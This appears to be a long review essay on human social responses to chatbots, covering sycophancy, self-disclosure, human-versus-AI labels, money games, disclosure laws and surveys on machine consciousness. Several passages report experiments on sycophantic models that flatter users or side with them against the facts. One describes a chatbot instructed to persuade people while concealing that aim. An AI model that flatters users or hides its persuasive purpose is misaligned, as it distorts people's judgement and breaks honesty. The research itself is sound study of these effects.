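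Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted version about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted version less than extroverts did and were less satisfied with it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people preferred chatbots similar to themselves. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a quiet partner. Their experiment was ten times larger than Castiello's, so it is better evidence about extroversion, although people may want different things from a debate and a friendly chat.

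Sharing an opinion mattered much more than sharing a personality. People found a model that argued for their own side more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. For trust, the standardised effect was 0.22 for a shared opinion and −0.07 for a shared personality. Part of this needs no social explanation, since people who think they are right have reason to think a source that agrees with them is competent. The warmth ratings are harder to explain that way, unless a good impression of one quality spread to the others. People also misjudged the models' influence, rating those that agreed with them as more persuasive but changing their opinions more after talking to those that disagreed.

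### Sycophantic answers

In that experiment, the model took a fixed side and sometimes happened to agree with the user, whereas chatbots often agree because of what the user has said. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user beyond what the facts support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found it in a wide range of requests for advice. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases in which the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

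The researchers then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after sycophantic replies, on scales of about seven points.

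| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the source's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the source's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

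Sycophancy affected people's judgement of the conflict more than their opinion of the chatbot. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. In the second experiment, telling half of the participants that a person had written the reply made no detectable difference to how much the reply changed their judgement.

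However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same paper, quote the instructions from the third experiment, in which the critical version had to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have trusted the sycophantic version more because they liked its support, or trusted the critical version less because it had condemned them. The researchers explain that a neutral version was hard to create because people often took neutral replies as support.

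In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more validated (d = 0.73), more cared for (d = 0.54) and more certain about what to do (d = 0.39), but they did not find its practical advice and perspectives detectably better (d = 0.07).

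In another experiment, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, then chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many people seem to have chosen the version they found most pleasant to talk to, without necessarily believing that it gave the best advice.

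### How much flattery people want

Comparisons with ordinary chatbots, which are already quite agreeable, suggest that a company can't always make a chatbot more popular by making it more sycophantic.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini. For one group, they instructed the model to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. A second group used a mildly sycophantic version, a third used a strongly sycophantic one, and the last used the model without such instructions. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.73 for trust and the ordinary one 4.26. The accuracy-first version also scored lower than the other three on respect and satisfaction. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any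 of these measures.

On one benchmark, the strongly sycophantic version agreed with users' stated views 89.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary version (50% would be neutral). The experiment had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small benefit from extra sycophancy. The instructions changed both the model's tone and its opinions, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement.

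A much larger experiment found that extra sycophancy slightly reduced approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before most decisions, people talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task. These differences are tiny, and the last was borderline significant, but they make an undetected preference for more flattery unlikely, at least in decisions of this kind.

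The results most likely differ because approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's ordinary chatbots and then levels off. Ibrahim's neutral version was probably below that level, and Cheng's critical version certainly was. Kadambi and colleagues found a similar pattern for warmth, which stopped adding to trust above a moderate level. The subject may also matter, since people may want comfort when discussing a quarrel but not when choosing investments.

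### Enjoying praise and believing it

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes experiments in which people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because the chatbots validated them, but became more certain of their views because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of arguments supporting a person's initial preference was the best predictor of their final decision, followed by agreement and then flattery.

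Flattery was also not enough to make people's decisions more extreme. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot moved away from their initial preference by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no conversation, even though the chatbot flattered them and gave 63% more arguments for that preference than against it. The chatbot probably raised enough points they had overlooked to outweigh its bias. This benefit disappeared when the chatbot was more sycophantic.

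Evidence conflicts on whether people notice sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). But Cheng and colleagues found that people called the sycophantic model objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one. Both findings can be true, because a questionnaire about excessive agreement directs attention to it, while someone who has just been told they were right in a quarrel may think the chatbot judged correctly.

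Compliments are easier to spot than agreement. In an experiment with 167 people, *When Flattery Backfires* found that a flattering shopping assistant seemed warmer but less authentic. In a study described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Those whose chatbot both adopted their opinion and complimented them became more sceptical and found the conversation less genuine. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarising what appears to be the same experiment, report that agreement without flattery increased trust.

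People may also be more forgiving of flattery from a machine. In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang report five studies of service robots, in which customers responded better to flattery from a robot than from a person, but preferred sincere praise from a person. Customers thought a human flatterer wanted something, whereas a robot seemed to have no motive. This counts against the claim that people treat machines just as they treat each other. The finding may apply less to chatbots, since users can easily suspect that the company behind a chatbot wants them to come back.

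None of these experiments repeats the most surprising part of Fogg and Nass's study, in which people responded well to praise they knew was unrelated to their work. Participants who trust a sycophantic chatbot may believe its praise, in which case they are mistaken about the facts rather than responding socially to empty words. Researchers could tell one group that the model has instructions to praise every essay. If this group still liked the model more than one that made no comment, they would be responding to flattery as the Media Equation predicts.

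### Confiding in a chatbot

Moon found that people told a computer more about themselves after it had disclosed something about itself. Later studies found the same with chatbots. In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), people asked a chatbot for recommendations, and the more it revealed in a message, the more they tended to reveal in reply. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes a study in which people disclosed more to a mental health chatbot that disclosed information about itself. In another study it describes, people disclosed more when a chatbot asked for information piece by piece instead of all at once, a method similar to Moon's gradual questioning.

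*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that the benefits of a chatbot's self-disclosure depend on whether it is relevant and seems appropriate. Most of those experiments used general statements, whereas a language model can invent an experience to match the user's current problem. A chatbot that mentions its own sleepless nights is making them up, while Moon's computer disclosed facts about itself. OpenAI's policy against giving ChatGPT a fictional past would rule out such inventions.

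The usual rival explanation is that people open up to a machine because it cannot judge them, and a related one is that they think it will keep their secrets. The 2024 work on health messaging describes a study in which people were more willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a human because they believed a machine would handle the information more securely. These motives differ, since someone may not be ashamed of a medical condition but still not want an employer to know about it.

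If people confide in a chatbot because it seems unable to judge them, they should confide less when it is more humanlike. Reciprocity predicts that they will confide more when it talks about itself, even though doing so is very humanlike. The disclosure experiments support reciprocity on this point, but the seeming absence of judgement may still explain why people confide in chatbots at all. If both influences are real, they could partly cancel out in comparisons with human partners, which might be why Zhou and colleagues found almost no average difference between disclosure to chatbots and disclosure to people.

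A chatbot that begins with a personal story may also prompt disclosure by showing the user how long and how intimate an answer should be, as a sample answer on a form would. Researchers could test this by showing some participants the same story as an earlier participant's answer. If those participants disclosed just as much, reciprocity would not be needed to explain the effect. Style alone can change how people write about themselves. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an experiment by Komura and Nomura in which two styles of dialogue led to differences in some linguistic features of people's disclosures, though other measures did not differ.

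These experiments leave open whether people return favours to a language model. Telling a chatbot about yourself can be a relief, so self-disclosure is weaker evidence of obligation than the dull colour comparisons that people completed for a helpful computer. A modern version of the colour experiment could have a chatbot give users good or poor help. Half of the users would then be asked to grade some of that chatbot's other answers, and the rest would grade a different company's chatbot. The researchers would have to choose a model that participants would never use again, because people might otherwise do the grading to get better help later.

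### Gendered names and voices

*A Cracked Mirror* (2026) describes earlier research in which a gendered name, voice, appearance or persona affected how people perceived and evaluated AI. People have also associated ChatGPT's abilities with gendered traits, although it has no explicit gender. This shows that people can see gender in a chatbot, but not that they judge its expertise on a topic by gender stereotypes, as participants at Stanford did.

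Jones and Zellou's study, the closest recent test, found no such effect. However, it used an app that presented facts, so it is not a good test of open conversation with a language model, in which people have longer to form an impression and may ask for advice on topics with stronger stereotypes.

Such a test is harder to run than it was in the 1990s, because naming a chatbot "Emily" in its instructions may change what the model writes as well as what the user expects. *A Cracked Mirror* notes that gendered patterns can emerge during a conversation and may not recur in the next one. If people trusted "David" more on technology, they might be responding to the name or to more confident answers. The safest design would generate the replies without any name and add one only on the user's screen. It should also include human tutors with the same names, because the stereotype may have weakened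 since 1997.

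## What changes when people know they are talking to a machine

To test how a label affects people's responses, researchers send everyone the same messages but tell some people that a person wrote them and others that a machine did. Because the messages are identical, any difference in response comes from the label. Putting a name on the user's screen after the model has written its replies is one form of this method. The method provides the human comparison group that most of the Stanford experiments lacked, and it is stricter than using a real human partner, who would write different things.

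The Media Equation predicts that telling people they are talking to a machine should matter little in such experiments. If a few social cues are enough to set off the same response whoever gives them, people who receive the same cues should respond in much the same way.

### Early tests of the label

Shechtman and Horowitz tried this with 130 undergraduates at Stanford, using the desert survival task from the teammate study. Each student typed a comment about each of twelve objects and, after a delay, received a scripted reply. Some students thought they were discussing the objects with a computer program, while others thought their partner was a student they had just met, who was now in the next room.

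Students wrote an average of 34.9 words per comment to the supposed human and 27.9 to the program. Two readers who did not know which label each student had been given guessed it correctly from the transcripts 79% of the time. They then counted statements about the relationship and not just the task, such as compliments, personal remarks, commands, concessions and sarcasm, and found 11.9 per conversation with the supposed human and 2.8 with the program. Longer comments explain little of this gap, since the rate per hundred words was still more than three times as high with the supposed human.

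Students' reactions to being bossed around differed even more clearly between the two labels. Half of the students received commanding replies ("Put it higher") and half received deferential ones. Under both labels, students recognised the commanding partner as more assertive, much as people in the Stanford personality study recognised a dominant computer. But they responded with more advice and commands only when they thought the partner was human. Assertive students with a commanding "human" partner made nearly three hostile remarks on average, while those who got the same replies from a "program" stayed calm. People can evidently recognise a machine's personality without reacting to it as they would to a person's.

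The fourfold difference in relationship statements is probably exaggerated. The readers chose what to count by listing the features that had helped them guess the label, so they counted the things that seemed to differ most. The word count does not have this problem. The students had also met the supposed human minutes earlier and might meet that person again on the way out, which gave them a practical reason to be friendly.

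Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, studied a more unequal relationship by giving 40 psychology students a mock job interview over an audio link. Everyone heard the same ten recorded questions in a man's voice, distorted so that it could pass for either a person on a poor connection or a speech program. A hidden camera recorded the students, who smiled during 13% of their answers to the "human" and 8% of their answers to the "computer". They filled silences in 47% of their answers to the "human" and 28% of their answers to the "computer".

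The interviewer then told half of the students that they had got the job. Successful applicants were more excited and liked the interviewer more, whichever label they had received. The label made no detectable difference to students' impressions of the interviewer. But Aharoni and Fridlund estimated that these comparisons had less than 30% statistical power, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

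The behavioural results also need caution. The judges scored 15 kinds of behaviour, but the final analysis included only smiles and silence-filling. The researchers dropped eight of the others because of low statistical power. If they calculated power from the differences they observed, as many researchers do, they would have dropped the behaviours that differed least between labels.

Even so, both experiments found that people made more social effort when they thought they were talking to a human. The second also suggests that people may rate a machine and a person alike while behaving differently towards them. CASA relies heavily on ratings, so it could overestimate how similar the responses are.

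### Empathy from a language model

The computers in these experiments could not really hold a conversation, but a language model can respond to what a person has just written. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, used this ability in nine studies with 6,282 people. In one of them, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while either an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply. A language model actually wrote every reply.

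People who thought a person had written to them found the reply more empathic than people who thought an AI had (d = 0.34). Across the studies, they also felt more supported and had more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect appeared with different models, reply lengths and delays. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that the supposedly human writer had used AI also rated the reply lower.

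Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated that study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a class. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) reports a somewhat larger effect among 272 people (d = 0.47). In the statistical output, replies labeled as human scored 9.15 out of 10 for empathy and those labeled as AI scored 8.46, though the accompanying text gives slightly lower averages. People found the AI's replies empathic under either label. The AI label lowered ratings of how much the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but had no clear effect on ratings of how well the writer understood them (p = 0.078).

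This pattern makes sense even without a theory of social responses. "I feel for you" reports a feeling, so people who think a program has no feelings have more reason to discount it than to discount an accurate summary of their problem. The label also changed how much effort the reply seemed to take, because another participant would have spent a minute writing it, while a program gave up nothing. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling another group that a person had picked the reply from a list in a few seconds.

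The label seems to matter less when people judge empathy directed at someone else. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice written for another person. GPT-4 wrote half of the texts and people wrote the other half, and the researchers varied the label independently of the true author. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect at the strict threshold of p < 0.01. However, average ratings were lower under the AI label on every measure, and 31% of the original participants could not recall the label.

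A second experiment with 500 people displayed the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's quality (d = 0.26) and of the author's emotional empathy (d = 0.21). But the true author mattered more than the label. GPT-4's advice scored higher than people's for quality (d = 0.53) and for understanding the reader's feelings (d = 0.68), whichever label it carried. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that outside raters still preferred AI replies when they knew who had written them.

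These studies do not show that people would choose a machine to comfort them. In the experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants rated the AI's replies more favourably but more often chose to receive a human's reply. They may have wanted another person's attention for its own sake, which a rating of the text would not measure.

### Closeness after a conversation

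In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied the start of a relationship. They had 492 students at German universities complete an adapted version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions that encourage self-disclosure. Participants answered eight questions and read a partner's answer to each, written in advance by either a real student or Google's PaLM 2 model playing a fictional student. They reported how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles.

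When everyone thought their partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions made participants feel closer to their partner than the real students' answers did (4.48 versus 3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. With small talk, the difference in closeness between AI and human answers was not significant.

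The researchers then varied the label on the personal conversations and analyzed data from 334 people. Across both kinds of author, closeness averaged 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label. Participants also wrote about 8% less to a partner labeled as AI, but the proportion of self-disclosing words hardly changed.

However, much of the gap in closeness existed before the personal questions began. During the conversation, closeness rose by 1.21 points under the human label and 1.03 under the AI label. Subtracting these gains from the final averages gives a starting gap of about 0.27 points, compared with 0.45 at the end. The AI label seems to have lowered people's starting point more than it weakened their response to the conversation, which supports the Media Equation more than the final scores do.

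The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the experiment does not establish this. Although the AI's average advantage nearly vanished under the AI label, the test of whether the advantage depended on the label was not significant (p = 0.155). PaLM 2 was also playing a 25-year-old student, so participants who thought they were talking to an AI read personal answers that could not be true. A chatbot that answered as a chatbot might have created either more closeness or less.

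The table compares the label effects in these experiments. The effect sizes for Shechtman and Horowitz, Aharoni and Fridlund, and Kleinert and colleagues are calculated from their published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Response | Human label | Machine label | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shechtman and Horowitz | Relationship statements | 11.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Shechtman and Horowitz | Words per comment | 34.9 | 27.9 | 0.55 |
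| Aharoni and Fridlund | Answers with a smile | 13% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Zhao | Empathy of the reply, out of 10 | 9.15 | 8.46 | 0.47 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Quality of advice, out of 5 | 3.91 | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness, out of 9 | 4.17 | 3.72 | 0.25 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Words written in total | 198 | 182 | 0.25 |

The label effects are smaller in the experiments with language models than in the older studies, but this does not show that people now treat machines more like humans. The older studies measured different responses, and their smaller samples made overestimates more likely. Even the two word counts come from different tasks, one of which involved a fellow student in the next room.

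### Sharing money with machines

Games with real money are a useful check on these ratings. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers, giving up money to punish the other player, whereas someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

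In recent experiments described in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), people were less willing to accept unfair offers from machines than from humans. In one, they demanded a larger minimum share from a language model than from a human. In another, they rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than the same offers from a person, and reported more negative emotions. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if people cared less about how machines treat them. Anger at a machine's unfair offer looks like a social response, but it is stronger than the response to a human, so it does not fit the Media Equation neatly. People may also have been angry with whoever used the machine to make the offer.

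Zhou and colleagues found that when people divide money themselves, they are less generous to machines than to humans. This makes people more likely to exploit machines, though a program has no use for money.

Zhou and colleagues found no such gap in trust, which does not require a player to care about the machine's welfare. Humanlike cues made no difference in Schimmelpfennig's trust game. Kleinert and colleagues also ran a trust game, but 47% of their participants sent the maximum amount, which left too little variation for a useful comparison.

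### Fairness when a model acts for someone

Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people may behave differently with machines because they apply different norms. They tested this with representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, 2,658 people in total. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions in the games were, without playing the games themselves. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their condition, which encouraged them to report what they thought others would consider appropriate, not just their own opinion.

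In the first experiment, 1,153 people judged 11 ways for a person to split £10 with a stranger. For half of the participants, the person had let a language model decide. Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, so people applied the same standard of fairness to the model. But the group judging the model's decisions rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate than the other group did, and the gap was largest for slightly selfish splits. On a scale from −1 to 1, giving away £4 scored 0.21 points lower when the model decided.

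Even an equal split scored 0.20 points lower when a machine chose it than when a human did. The split was no less fair, since both people received the same amounts either way. Participants may have objected to letting a machine decide at all, as they might object to someone having an assistant write a condolence letter.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people judged whether it was appropriate to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they judged it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a human's. The researchers had expected this difference to be largest for stingy offers, but it was significant only for offers of more than half. Refusing a person's generosity can be insulting, and participants may have thought that refusing a model's was less likely to insult anyone. If so, people relax the rules of politeness for machines but keep the same idea of what is fair.

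Participants were no less accepting when the model rejected an offer on someone's behalf. But a human stood to gain or lose the money in every condition. The study therefore shows how people judge the use of a machine in dealings between humans, and is weaker evidence of how they would treat a machine that acted for itself.

### What a weaker Media Equation gives up

A defender of the Media Equation can reply that the theory requires people to respond socially to machines, but not as much as they do to humans. Students still made some relationship statements when they believed they were talking to a program, and participants in the closeness study grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI. Shechtman and Horowitz also accepted that people have some social reactions to computers. They suggested that habit, using ordinary language or playful pretence might produce some relationship talk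 with any partner, and that wanting to build a relationship adds much more when the partner is human.

This defence is reasonable, but it requires the theory to give up more than the claim that people treat machines and humans identically. The research recipe also becomes less useful, because replacing a person with a machine can still predict the direction of an effect but no longer its size, which a designer would need to know before relying on a finding about people.

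The concession also weakens mindlessness as an explanation. In Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment, learning that the partner was a program reduced relationship talk by about three-quarters, so the students evidently used what they knew about machines. Gambino and colleagues could answer that the word "computer" activates a learned script for dealing with machines. But then a theory of social cues also has to explain when a label affects people more than the cues in the messages do.

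A weaker theory also needs a better test, because otherwise almost any friendly phrase can count as support. Shechtman and Horowitz counted statements such as "Agreed" and "Should be rated higher", which a student might also write on a worksheet that nobody would read. To show that some of the 2.8 statements were social, researchers would need a third group who commented on the objects without a partner.

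The label effects suggest a more specific theory. People seem to respond less strongly to machines than to people when the response depends on the partner caring about them or benefiting from what they do. They respond more similarly to both when the content of the messages is enough to produce the response. That would explain why the label made no detectable difference to how far sycophantic replies swayed people in Cheng's experiment. This theory is a better guide than the general claim that people treat machines socially, but researchers still need to test it on responses chosen in advance.

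### Laws that require disclosure

Laws on chatbot disclosure are based on the idea that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Some are also based on the assumption that this knowledge will make users less attached or easier to protect. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on it the month before.

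Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that users learn they are interacting with an AI. According to the law firm Covington, this duty also covers virtual assistants and AI companions. Companies must tell users this clearly and no later than their first interaction, though Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that there may be an exemption if it is obvious that the system is an AI. William Fry, an Irish law firm, says the rules cover systems already on the market and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

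As enacted in 2025, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York also requires regular reminders.

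### Whether disclosure changes anything

A notice that a chatbot is a machine can correct a false belief or remind people of something they already know. Rubin's experiments suggest that a correction matters, because people find a reply less empathetic once they attribute it to an AI. The experiments do not show that a reminder would have the same effect on people who chose to talk to a chatbot.

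In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a prominent notice modelled on the European rule. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to hide that aim.

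| Notice | Rise in support for the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, with aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no meaningful effect on persuasion, and an equivalence test ruled out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. It also did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Participants had noticed the label, since 98% of the group that saw only the label remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no notice. Almost 30% of the people who saw no notice wrongly remembered seeing one.

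The experiment shows that the label was redundant, but it doesn't test whether knowing that one's partner is a machine makes a difference. Such a test needs some participants who believe they are talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite one such experiment, in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. Together with the sycophancy results, this suggests that telling people they are talking to a chatbot would do little to protect them from its arguments, even if they had believed it was human.

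Disclosing the chatbot's aim worked much better, cutting its persuasive effect roughly in half. People argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt slightly colder towards the chatbot. They had already heard that it represented a campaign promoting the policy, so the extra effect probably came from learning how it would try to persuade them or that it had instructions to hide its purpose. The researchers disclosed these facts together, so they cannot say which mattered more. People would probably also become warier of a human campaigner after reading such instructions, so the result is compatible with people treating the chatbot as a social actor.

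### Reminders for people who already know

A short political conversation provides little evidence about how people respond to a companion chatbot they talk to every evening. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may fail because such users already know they are talking to a machine. They cite several studies in which this knowledge did not prevent strong attachments.

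The researchers also think reminders could do harm. If people confide in a chatbot because it cannot judge them, a reminder that it is not human might encourage them to confide more and so become more attached. The reminder might also make an isolated person feel more alone, and they warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The argument that reminders may be useless is stronger than the argument that they increase attachment. Kleinert and colleagues found that an AI label slightly lowered closeness and left self-disclosure almost unchanged. However, their participants were students in a single conversation with a stranger, so they had no existing relationship to lose. The study also excluded people with mental health problems, who may be among those most at risk from a badly timed reminder.

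No published trial appears to have directly tested whether repeated reminders work or backfire among regular users of companion chatbots. A trial could randomly assign adult users to a single notice or to a reminder every three hours, then track their loneliness, attachment and time spent with the chatbot for several months. It should also test the timing of reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that reminders may be less harmful during ordinary conversations than when someone is seeking comfort, and a reminder set to appear every three hours could come up in either situation.

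## Whether users think chatbots have minds

Reminding regular users that a chatbot is a machine may achieve little because they already know. But people can know this and still think the machine has experiences. In a May 2026 opinion article, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious (ScienceAlert, *Is AI Conscious?*, 2026).

A user can act socially towards a chatbot by thanking it, describe it in mental terms by complaining that it "got confused by the dates", or believe that it has experiences, for example that being confused feels like something to it. People can do any of these without the others. An angry user may call a chatbot stupid and forgetful without ever typing "please", and a farmer may be sure that sheep feel pain without treating them socially.

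Users' descriptions of a chatbot in mental terms are especially poor evidence that they believe it has a mind. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users regularly attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they said had none. They did this most reliably when the system produced language and responded to their input. These users may have been taking the intentional stance to predict what the system would do, or playing along with a character.

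### What the Media Equation predicts about belief

If people are polite to machines mindlessly, as Nass and Moon argued, they don't consider whether the machine has feelings. People who believe a chatbot has feelings should therefore be about as polite to it as people who don't. The theory does not predict how many people hold that belief.

The share of users who think chatbots have minds still matters for how researchers interpret politeness. Reeves and Nass thought that people rarely mistook a computer for a human, so politeness to a desktop computer needed an unusual explanation. A user who suspects that a chatbot has feelings has the same reason to be polite to it as to another person. If most users thought this way, their politeness would be weak evidence that they were responding mindlessly.

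### How the wording of a survey changes the answer

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. Of 300 people, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, according to the research firm TrendWatching. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". That claim is much stronger than the result supports, because the 67% includes everyone who attributed any consciousness to ChatGPT, even if they thought it had only a trace or didn't want to rule it out.

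The public looks much more sceptical when asked a different question. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving or feeling things from one's own point of view, for example by seeing, hearing or being in pain. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had it was 5%. The average was 16%, because a minority gave much higher estimates. Among 582 AI researchers who answered the same survey, the median was 1%.

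The same opinions could produce both results. A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents gave a chance of 5% or more. If Dreksler and colleagues had counted everyone who answered above zero, they could have reported that most Americans think AI may already be conscious. The phrase "some degree" can also cover either a small chance that a chatbot is fully conscious or certainty that it is slightly conscious.

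Even the form of a forecast can affect the result. In Dreksler's survey, some members of the American public estimated the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by a given date, and their median answer for 2100 was 60%. Others named the year by which the chance would reach 90%, and their median answer was 2075. These two medians are inconsistent. The researchers say that people who had to name a year may have given forecasts that were too early because they could not answer "never". However, when the researchers fitted a full forecast to each person's answers, the median dates did not differ significantly between the two versions of the question.

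People's answers also depend on whether the question mentions consciousness. In the ten-country study, 75% rated a chatbot as conscious to some degree on a scale, but under 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they explained what had made it seem human or not. If people form this belief only when a questionnaire asks about it, the belief cannot have caused their earlier politeness to the chatbot.

### Changes since ChatGPT

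The share of US adults who think that sentient AI already exists changed little after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In surveys by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, it was about 18% in 2021 and about one in five in 2023. We would expect a larger rise if fluent conversation convinces people that machines have experiences. The people who said in 2021 that sentient AI existed can't have been thinking of ChatGPT, and may have had robots or films in mind.

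The Sentience Institute also found that people perceived more mind in existing AI in 2023 than in 2021, including a greater capacity to think analytically. Someone can credit a program with analytical thinking without believing it feels anything, so this may be a change in how people describe AI. The result is also modest, since only nine of 93 comparisons between the two years were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about five at the usual threshold.

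No national survey from 2026 appears to have reported how many people think current chatbots are conscious. On 30 April 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults how likely it was that some AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness". No answer drew more than 28%. Because the question was about future AI, the results don't show how many people think today's chatbots are conscious. The detailed figures from 2024 and earlier concern much weaker models than people use now, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

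### Machines, tools or companions

Surveys can't show what causes these beliefs. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether how others talk about language models affects them. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video was under five minutes long and included the same basic explanation of how models learn from data. One then presented models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described suitable tasks. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

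Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the capacities into three groups. The table compares people who watched the companion video with everyone else.

| Rating | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional" capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
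| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. But an emotional rating of 2.15 is still close to the bottom of the scale, so most viewers probably denied less firmly that models have feelings but didn't come to believe it. The cognitive ratings are higher partly because they cover capacities such as "doing computations", which a pocket calculator has. People can agree that a model computes or remembers without believing that it has experiences.

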